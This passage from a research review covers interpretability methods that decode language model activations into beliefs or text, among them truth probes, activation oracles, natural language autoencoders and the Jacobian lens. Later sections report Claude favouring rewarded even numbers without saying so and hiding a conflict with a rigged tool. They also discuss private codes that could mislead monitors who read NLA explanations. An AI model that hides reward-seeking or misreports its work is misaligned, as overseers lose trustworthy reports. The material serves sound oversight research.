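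On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.7 to 80.4 per cent, but it had to come from TruthfulQA questions. A direction from science questions improved three smaller models by only 5 to 13 percentage points on TruthfulQA and made them 11 to 27 points worse on a test of everyday sentence completion. Across five models, directions for different kinds of question were mostly close to perpendicular. The science direction also failed to improve answers that a model wrote freely, although choosing the best of the model's five attempts would have raised accuracy by almost 11 points.

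A high score can also come from something simpler than knowledge of the answer. Models do better on easy or familiar questions, so a probe that recognises such questions will often predict correctness. Three studies from 2026 checked what activations add to other evidence:

- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe on activations with predictions from features of the prompt. The activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most, which was within the noise.
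- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to information from the model's output. The chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points on one task and by 3 to 6 points on multiple-choice questions.
- Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer correctly from its own activations and from those of other models. On standard tests, its own were no better. The researchers suspect that this is because models tend to agree on the answers, which could hide any private knowledge.

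In contrast, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. Models can therefore contain usable information that they don't express. But estimating a statistic from activations is different from finding a mark that indicates whether the model believes a sentence.

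Correctness is also a poor proxy for belief, because beliefs can be false. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes the related point that a model must encode whether it will refuse a question or make up an answer, since the model itself determines which it does, but it need not represent whether the answer is correct, since that depends on the world.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and only indirectly whether its answer is true. For one class of false answers, the activations largely overlapped with those for true answers, so standard detectors failed to tell them apart. This is a problem for a lie detector or a fact checker. But if the model believed those false answers, we would expect a belief detector to group them with the true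 ones.

### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what a representation would have to be like to count as a belief. With people, one can offer a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if it snows, and see which bet they choose. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. Researchers can, however, inspect and change its internal states, so Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions for those states. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. This is roughly how Marks and Tegmark's truth directions do:

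| Condition | What it requires | Marks and Tegmark's directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model ought to know the answer | Good on simple, settled facts |
| Coherence | The readings respect logic, survive rephrasing and extend to combinations such as "A and B" | Mixed, since negation can change the direction |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | Doubtful, for the same reason |
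| Use | The model relies on the representation as one would rely on a belief | Some support, from true-or-false questions |

The accuracy condition assumes that a model's success depends partly on getting things right. Researchers can test it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. A probe could therefore pass by tracking one of those properties instead of truth. Researchers can't test the condition on disputed questions in economics or philosophy, which are among the ones where people most want to know what a model thinks.

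Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer shouldn't be confident that it is both even and odd. However, coherence is too weak a test by itself, as the method of Burns and colleagues shows.

Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. If each subject needed its own probe, the model might still track truth piecemeal, but nobody could read its beliefs on a new subject. Better methods could show that a model is more uniform than it now appears. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers for logically more complex sentences, perhaps because the model has to evaluate "A" and "B" before "A and B". A decoder that chose the layer by complexity could still count as uniform. The nearly unrelated directions that Armstrong and colleagues found are harder to reconcile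 with a single representation of truth.

To test whether models use the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along it while a model judged whether a statement was true. The shifts made models treat false statements as true and vice versa. This is useful evidence, but the task is narrow, and the direction might matter only when a model has to say "true" or "false".

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. Someone is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model relies on a belief that umbrellas keep people dry, pushing that belief towards "false" should make it recommend the newspaper, even though no one asked it whether umbrellas keep people dry. Passing tests like this on many subjects would make a much stronger case for belief. On the present evidence, the truth directions are belief-like for simple statements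 but fall well short of showing what a model believes in general.

### Neurons as reasons

A probe for truth usually classifies a statement as true or false. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, instead treat each neuron as a reason that counts for or against propositions to varying degrees. Dark clouds, for instance, are a strong reason to expect rain and a weaker reason to expect a party to move indoors. Because one reason can support several propositions, the method doesn't require each neuron to have a single meaning.

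The researcher first chooses a set of situations, such as labelled images. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true, so "the image shows a 3" is the set of images labelled 3. The neuron's activations in all the situations form a list x, and this list updates a starting probability b for each situation w:

b′(w) = b(w) · exp(x(w)) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Situations in which the neuron is strongly active become more probable. The neuron's strength as a reason for a proposition A is half the natural logarithm of the change in the odds:

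strength = ½ ln(odds of A after the update / odds of A before it)

Suppose there are four equally likely images, two of which show a 3. A neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on those two and 0 on the others. The odds of a 3 start at 1 to 1 and become exp(2) + exp(1) to 2, or about 5 to 1. The neuron's strength for "the image shows a 3" is then about 0.81. To combine several neurons, one adds their activations on each image and calculates the strength again.

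Hornischer and Leitgeb applied this to LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits, with 1,024 test images as the situations. In their example, a neuron has a strength of 2.36 for the digit 3, which multiplies the odds by about 112 and would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 93 per cent. Strengths were fairly low in early layers and higher in later ones, and each output neuron counted strongly for its own digit and against the others.

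These strengths come from correlations between activations and labels, so they measure the information in the neurons. To test whether the network uses that information, the researchers edited 20 neurons in a hidden layer, chosen for their strength for or against a digit. Changing the neurons that counted most strongly against the digit in an image made the network give another answer every time, for all digits except 1. This is weak evidence, since a large disruption might do the same. It is much harder to make the network answer with a chosen digit when the image shows a different one. This worked about 60 per cent of the time, except for 3, 4 and 9.

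The method measures how strong a reason each neuron gives for a proposition, rather than labeling the neuron with a phrase, but the result depends on which situations are chosen. If "the image shows a 3" and "the image shows two open curves, one above the other" are true of exactly the same images in the sample, every neuron has the same strength for both, so the calculation can't show which one the network represents. A neuron may also give a reason to think that something is so without the network believing it, since other neurons may outweigh that reason.

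### Goals and suppositions

There is much less evidence about goals. Chalmers wrote in 2025 that existing work paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. One obstacle is the lack of known correct answers for training a probe. Researchers can compute the true position of an Othello board from the moves, but to train a probe for goals they would need to know what the network's goals are, which is what they are trying to find out.

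Interventions could still separate goals from beliefs. For example, the thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a target of 70. Changing the represented temperature to 70 turns the heating off, while changing the target to 80 keeps it on until the room reaches 80. Both numbers stand for temperatures, but changing them has different effects because the thermostat uses the first to track the room's temperature and the second to control it. The equivalent test in a language model would be to make it represent an outcome as already achieved and see whether it stops working towards it.

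The nearest result concerns planning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that forms an early representation of where its output will end, which then influences the output leading up to that point. This representation has the direction of fit of a goal, since it guides the output towards what it represents. But the goal is only for a piece of output, and doesn't show that the model has lasting aims that it pursues across conversations.

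Goldstein and Levinstein are similarly cautious, based on how models behave. They find strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether what models write is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They consider the way models act in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of plans.

Suppositions raise a different problem because they work like beliefs for a limited time. Someone may suppose that it is raining, conclude that the umpires will cancel the match if it is, and still go out without an umbrella. If a truth probe returned "true" for "it is raining" during the supposition, it could be detecting what the model accepts only for the sake of argument. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the state still affects the model's answers after the supposition ends. The text-game experiments can't settle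 this because they include no questions about anything outside the game.

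## Models trained to describe activations in sentences

A probe tests only for propositions that a researcher has already thought of, and a dictionary returns concepts without grammar. A verbalizer has neither limit, because it is a language model and can write any sentence. The difficulty is making what it writes depend on the activation. Methods differ mainly in how they train the verbalizer to do this, and the earliest ones don't train it.

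### Inserting an activation into a prompt

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes the general method. A researcher runs a source prompt through a network and copies the activation at one layer and position. They then run a second prompt, the target, and overwrite one of its activations with the copy. The rest of the network runs as usual and generates a completion. For example, the source could be the story about the key and the chest, and the target could be "Here is a short description of x:", with the copied activation in place of x.

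The researcher chooses the prompt, position, model and layer to take an activation from, and those to insert it into. Some older methods are particular choices of these. The logit lens, for instance, inserts the activation at the last layer, so the network performs only its final step, which ranks the tokens of the vocabulary. VocabProj does the same ranking for a latent's direction. *SelfIE* (2024) also relies on the model's own ability to write, and has the model explain its activations in free text.

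These methods need no training data, but they insert an activation at a point where the network has never had a similar one, and the results can be poor. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) averaged a small Qwen model's activations over a scientific document and inserted the average into a prompt. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt was the opening of an abstract for the model to continue, the text was somewhat related to the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. Such failures are weak evidence about the activation, because a different prompt might have worked.

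### Training on questions with known answers

LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about a model's activations. The researchers give the model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its activations during the conversation that follows. Another language model writes questions and answers about the instruction. The verbalizer then learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations. As Barez and colleagues explain, this training addresses the problem of unfamiliar input that hampers Patchscopes, although the verbalizer may still fail on activations unlike those in its training data.

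Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training in the hope of getting a verbalizer that can answer almost any question. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trainable weights. Its prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the activation h at each placeholder to

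h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation to describe and ‖v‖ is its length. The added vector always has the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength. It also lets the oracle accept a latent's direction or the difference between two activations.

The training set has about a million examples of three types. Some are LatentQA's questions about instructions. Others are yes-or-no questions from existing classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest can be made from any text without human answers, because the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations in the original text. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples, and the oracle trained on the one that included this prediction task did better on most tests. Training on the full million examples improved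 the results further.

The oracle may answer correctly only because it has recovered the input text and reasoned from that, a problem known as text inversion. A test that rules this out must ask about information that is absent from the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used models that had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food. They gave the oracle activations from the prompt "My name is" followed by a person's name, then asked about the facts. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with an untrained verbalizer to about 14 per cent with the oracle, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku it reached 35 per cent. The oracle therefore extracts information that is not in the input text, but it misses most of the facts the models had learned, since the open models answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly. Some of the missing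 facts may not be in the activations for a name.

An oracle will answer a question even when the activation does not contain the answer, because its training never rewards it for expressing doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes using better conversational data, taking activations from several layers at once, and injecting them more strongly. A recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes these changes furthest, feeding activations from every layer of the model into the matching layer of the oracle and training the oracle on about 288,000 examples.

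All these oracles must be trained on questions with known answers, or on text to predict, so they are limited by the same lack of known answers as a probe for goals.

### The round trip from vector to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets around the missing answer key by checking a description against the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

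‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations. This is the reconstruction term of a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of English in place of the list of latent strengths.

Both models start as copies of the target model, whose activations they will describe. The researchers give the verbalizer a fixed prompt to describe a vector, and replace one token's starting vector with the activation. They first multiply the activation by a large constant, perhaps because this helps it pass through the early layers undisturbed. The verbalizer then writes up to about 500 tokens.

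The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one under study. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and its activation at the last token is the starting point for the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld note that this activation is the state of a network that has just read a description, not the state the researchers want to reconstruct. A learned linear map with an added constant converts this activation into the reconstruction.

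Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. By this definition, a good explanation need not be true or even readable. If the verbalizer wrote "banana" for every French text and the reconstructor learned to turn "banana" into the average activation for French, the pair would score as well as if the verbalizer had written "French". Other parts of the training keep the text readable.

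### Why the two halves learn differently

For a given text, the reconstructor's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so the researchers can calculate and make the small change to each weight that would bring ĥ closer to h. This is ordinary regression, with texts as inputs and activations as targets.

The verbalizer's weights affect the error only through the words it picks. Suppose it must choose between "rabbit", which leads to an error of 0.2, and "hare", which leads to an error of 0.5. A small change to the weights might raise the probability of "rabbit" from 0.60 to 0.61. If the verbalizer had already picked "rabbit", the text stays the same and so does the error, which leaves no slope to follow. The thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE cause the same trouble. The average error does change smoothly, from

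0.60 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.320

to 0.317, but calculating it exactly would mean going through every text the verbalizer could write.

Reinforcement learning estimates the slope from samples. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors receive higher rewards. Training then makes the descriptions that are better than their group's average more likely and the others less likely. If four descriptions have errors of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.35, so the first two become more likely. A replication on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used groups of eight descriptions and 500 rounds of training.

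The two models train at the same time. In each round, the reconstructor takes one regression step on the new descriptions, while the verbalizer's reward is computed from the reconstructor's output with the reconstructor held fixed.

### The warm start and the penalty

The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the target model, and a verbalizer that has never seen an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use supervised training before this training begins. They cut off text snippets at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each snippet and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This warm start gives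 an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

The summaries are guesses by a model that receives the text but not the activation. They also set the form of the verbalizer's later explanations. For example, Claude's instructions require the last feature to describe the very end of the snippet, and the finished verbalizer's explanations still end with a paragraph about the last token.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty holds the verbalizer close to its warm start. The quantity to maximise becomes

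reward − β · D

where β sets the strength of the penalty and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. A word whose probability rises from 0.4 to 0.5 contributes about 0.1 to D, while one that rises from 0.001 to 0.5 contributes about 3.1. A private code of improbable words is therefore expensive. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text even as their FVE rose.

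FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. These scores aren't directly comparable to the 0.65 or more of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues study other models and layers, and they first scale every activation to length 1, so their score doesn't reflect differences in length.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much of the result comes from the warm start by tampering with Claude's summaries in experiments on Qwen2.5-7B. When every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer copied the sentence at first, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 rounds. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor.

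False summaries were another matter. The researchers asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but untrue, and trained a second NLA on them:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up with almost the same FVE, although one was far less truthful. This may be because Claude still quoted the last words of the snippet correctly when told to make things up, and reconstruction depends mostly on the paragraph about the last token. The experiment used a small model and little data, and even its normal NLA was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Even so, the results strongly suggest that reconstruction alone doesn't select true descriptions, and that much of an NLA's plausibility comes from the summaries it started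 from.

### One explanation, part by part

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the beginning of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They ran the NLA on the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The explanation has five parts:

| Claim in the explanation | The actual text | Closest kind of sentence |
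|---|---|---|
| This is a humorous verse, containing "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick", about a rabbit | Verse about a carrot, without that line or a rabbit | Trigger for the verse, content for the rabbit |
| It comes from a playful poetry collection headed "Foolish poetry!" | No such heading | Trigger |
| The surrounding text is amateur writing, with a request for rhymes and a line about a white jacket | Neither is there | Trigger |
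| This is the second line of a two-line joke that reveals a rabbit | It is the first line of two | Trigger for the position, content for the joke |
| The last word is "rabbit", then a line break, which sets up an ending such as "He was a hungry rabbit" | The last word is "it", then a line break | Trigger for the last word, use for the ending |

The sorting takes some interpretation, because the explanation is phrased almost entirely as a description of a text and contains no claim that the network represents or plans anything. If its sentences are read as trigger sentences, which are claims about what produced the activation, many are false, and anyone with the prompt can check them. "Rabbit" is also false on this reading, yet it appears in all five parts. The natural way to make it true is to read it as a content sentence, that the network represents a rabbit, or as a use sentence, that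 the network is preparing to end the couplet with "rabbit".

The reader infers a plan about a rabbit from a text about a rabbit. The model's rhyme supports this inference, as does an experiment in which steering with an edited explanation changed the rhyme about half the time. But by the same reasoning, the reader would also conclude that the network represents the white jacket, and nothing supports that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for recurring themes and distrusting details.

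### Cost and reuse

Training NLAs takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning that raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in 10 processor-hours. Reading activations with an NLA is also slow, because each one requires generating about 500 tokens of text. A 10,000-token transcript therefore requires about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical.

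Researchers can sometimes reuse an existing NLA instead of training a new one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA loses little FVE when applied to lightly retrained versions of its target model. Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models, including one for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, whose Hugging Face page (*nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*) lists an FVE of 0.752.

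Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed the directions of SAE latents to Gemma's released verbalizer, which had not been trained to label them, and got passable labels for some. They call the test unscientific and don't know why it works. They also tried the reverse, giving the reconstructor a latent's existing label, but the resulting vector almost never resembled the latent's direction. The reconstructor was trained on long descriptions, which are very unlike short labels.

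### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. It returns a ranked list of words instead of sentences, but it does not need a second language model.

Suppose h is the activation at some layer and at position t. A small change to h alters the final-layer activations at t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, one entry for each pair of numbers, and the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

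J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ at or after t

score of word w = u_w · N(Jh)

As in VocabProj, u_w is the stored vector for a token and N is the model's final rescaling. With J left out, this is the logit lens, which assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. Suppose the output vectors for "the" and "spider" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the later layers on average swap an activation's two numbers. For h = (1, 0.2), the logit lens puts "the" first. Multiplying by J gives (0.2, 1), which puts "spider" first. (The rescaling doesn't affect the order here.)

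The averaging matters because a direction's effect depends on what the model is doing in a given prompt. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the "spider" direction makes "8" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated prompts, effects specific to one question should mostly average out, leaving the direction's tendency to make the word "spider" more likely.

On that prompt, the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 give "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time. Swapping the middle step also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, so the "ant" direction was probably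 not just encoding the answer "6".

### A small workspace

Global workspace theory holds that information in the human brain becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared store that many specialised processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues also argue that language models have something that works similarly, which they call the J-space. It consists of the activations that one can build by adding up a few of these word directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in activations.

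Several experiments support the comparison. When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list even though the output never mentioned fruit. Different questions also draw on the same contents, so a single edit swapping "France" for "China" could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the correct new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength.

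Other processing bypasses the J-space. Changing its "Spanish" direction altered the model's answers about a passage but not the language the model wrote in. Line length is a clearer example. When the model continued a passage with lines of even width, no numbers appeared in the word list, and altering the number directions did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had information about line length in both cases, but represented it in words only when the task required it.

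The experiments on verbal report can fairly be criticised as circular, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words and then finds that they affect words. The reasoning experiments are less open to this objection. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a direction for the unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from altering the J-space at later layers.

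This is good evidence that this kind of reasoning depends heavily on a small, word-like part of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that models share the brain's architecture. A transformer has no separate processors competing for entry and no loops within a single pass. The researchers also take no position on whether any of this involves experience.

The lens has one direction per token, so it mostly finds concepts that have a single-token name. "Golden Gate Bridge" takes several tokens, and the researchers have only begun to extend the method to phrases. Swapping number words often failed, which could mean that the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or that its number concepts don't line up with the tokens. The lens's word lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they only give the next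 word. Like a list of labelled latents, a word list doesn't show which concepts are bound to each other.

### Choosing between the methods

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the word "reader" for any method that turns an activation into text. The readers differ in what they need and in what they return:

| Method | Output | Source of training signal | Cost | Main advantage |
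|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with labels | List of labelled latents | Reconstruction, with labels added later | Large dictionary to train, cheap to run | Each entry can be tested separately |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | Free text | None | One completion per reading | Shows what the unaltered model can put into words |
| Activation oracle | Answer to a question | Known answers and neighbouring text | About 10 H100 hours for an 8B model | Can be asked about one chosen property |
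| NLA | Several paragraphs | Summaries, then reconstruction | Hundreds of H100 hours for a 27B model, 500 tokens per reading | Can raise something nobody asked about |
| Jacobian lens | Ranked list of words | None, only measured effects | 1,000 prompts, then one matrix per layer | Each word comes with a direction to swap |

An NLA describes an activation without being asked a question, so it can reveal things a researcher would not have known to ask an oracle about. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. If someone had asked an oracle whether the user was Russian, a "yes" would have been weaker evidence, because the question itself suggests the answer. However, an NLA may leave out the one property a researcher cares about, and the omission is only weak evidence that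 the property is absent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get both by retraining their verbalizer to answer questions. The retrained model did better than one with no earlier training in reading activations. But training a model first to reproduce the preceding text, which is simpler and takes less compute, often worked about as well. Small changes in a question's wording also shifted scores by around 10 per cent.

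Only the verbalizers can state a whole proposition, including its roles and negations, but a language model supplies the grammar. A verbalizer that detects "nurse", "warn" and "pilot" in an activation will write a sentence in which one person warns the other, whether or not it has decoded who warns whom. With an SAE or a Jacobian lens, the reader would see that the roles were missing.

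## Whether the generated sentences are true of the network

A verbalizer can produce a fluent sentence about any activation, so fluency is not evidence that the sentence is true. Claims about the input are the easiest to check, and they are wrong too often for any single claim to be reliable.

### False claims about the input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the explanations into separate claims and compared each with the text. Many were false, and the share of false claims stayed roughly constant over training while reconstruction improved.

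The NLA's false claims were usually related to the text. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Its claims about a text's theme were true more often than its claims about specific details, such as alleged quotations.

The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token appeared in the explanations for the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Repetition is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but a mistake that the verbalizer makes habitually would recur too.

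These results concern only claims about the input. An NLA that generates made-up quotations may well generate made-up motives too, but nobody knows how often.

Training against false claims can make explanations more accurate, but it can also make them vague. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones for the last 50 rounds of training, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague instead. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA's explanation wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalised NLA's explanation mentioned a "likely university setting".

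### What the reconstruction depends on

If false claims contributed nothing to reconstruction, the reconstructor could be used to identify them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

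They also checked for a private code, in which the verbalizer's words carry information beyond their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with training. Cutting the explanations to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, as expected when information is removed. The NLA therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of its sentences.

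That meaning may be quite general. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed one claim at a time to a false alternative. The unedited explanations scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (mismatched activations) to 1 (perfect reconstruction). Changing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims. Paraphrasing again did little harm, but hiding the content words made the score collapse.

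The 2 per cent is a lower bound. In a related control, the reconstruction score detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the test of specific claims had the same detection rate, the true figure would be about 7 per cent, still a small minority.

A verbalizer and its reconstructor can also develop a private code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer used some false wording that its own reconstructor relied on but a separately trained reconstructor made little use of. The larger NLAs show less sign of this, perhaps because their warm start and penalty keep their wording closer to ordinary English.

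### Picking out a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right state. In their example, an explanation describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to locate the state from the listed words alone. If so, deleting the clause about bad news would not change the score. Replacing that clause with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

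Researchers could distinguish these versions by changing the state. If the state makes the model soften bad news, changing it should make the model blunter, as replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the capital that Claude named.

Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion results in the same way. In their view, a false but related claim lies closer to the activation than an unrelated one, so deleting it worsens the reconstruction more, and true claims tend to be the closest. The results fit this interpretation, but they would also fit a reconstructor that was weakly sensitive to truth. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment didn't test any clause about what a state does.

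A short proof in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* generalises the example of an NLA that writes "banana" for French. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and s a rule that rewrites every text as a different text and can be undone. For example, s could swap "rewarded" and "penalized" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies s and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

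R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction is identical, but the explanation now means the opposite to a person reading it. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't rule this out. The proof doesn't show that real NLAs swap words like this, and the paraphrase tests make it unlikely that the Claude NLAs do so on a large scale.

The objection is right as a criticism of the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this. They base their case for NLAs on other evidence, starting with what happens when they edit an explanation.

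### Editing the explanation

In the NLA's explanation of the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a difference Δ. They then changed the activation at the line break to

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the edit. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked cleanly only about half the time. Some lines fell apart, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

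Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5. The NLA for Haiku was trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the weak results on Opus may come partly from reading the wrong layer.

The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the edit could have worked just by making that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Claude in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, then asked for a random odd number as the user. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. According to the NLA's explanations, even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" and added the resulting direction at one token of the system prompt. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often,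 and more often than when they added a random direction, although the edit included neither a particular number nor the word "odd".

Small changes to the prompt affected whether Claude gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour on Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice. They deny that this makes the state a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs could respond to the edit in the same way. They also suggest that the edit may act like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised.

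If so, the edit could work even if the original explanation was wrong about the state it described. Using a random direction as a control doesn't test for this. A better control would be to apply the "penalized" edit to a prompt that never mentioned rewards and check whether the model still avoided even numbers.

### Checking by other methods

Some explanations led to claims that could be checked against other evidence. When Claude unexpectedly replied in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian early, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

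In another case, they asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on it. An attribution graph, which estimates how features affect an output, supported this. A feature for "ends in 91", active before the tool ran, outweighed one for "ends in 92".

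These are the strongest cases for NLAs, because the other methods could have contradicted the explanations. But this kind of check requires something besides the explanation to examine. Researchers have no separate record of a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

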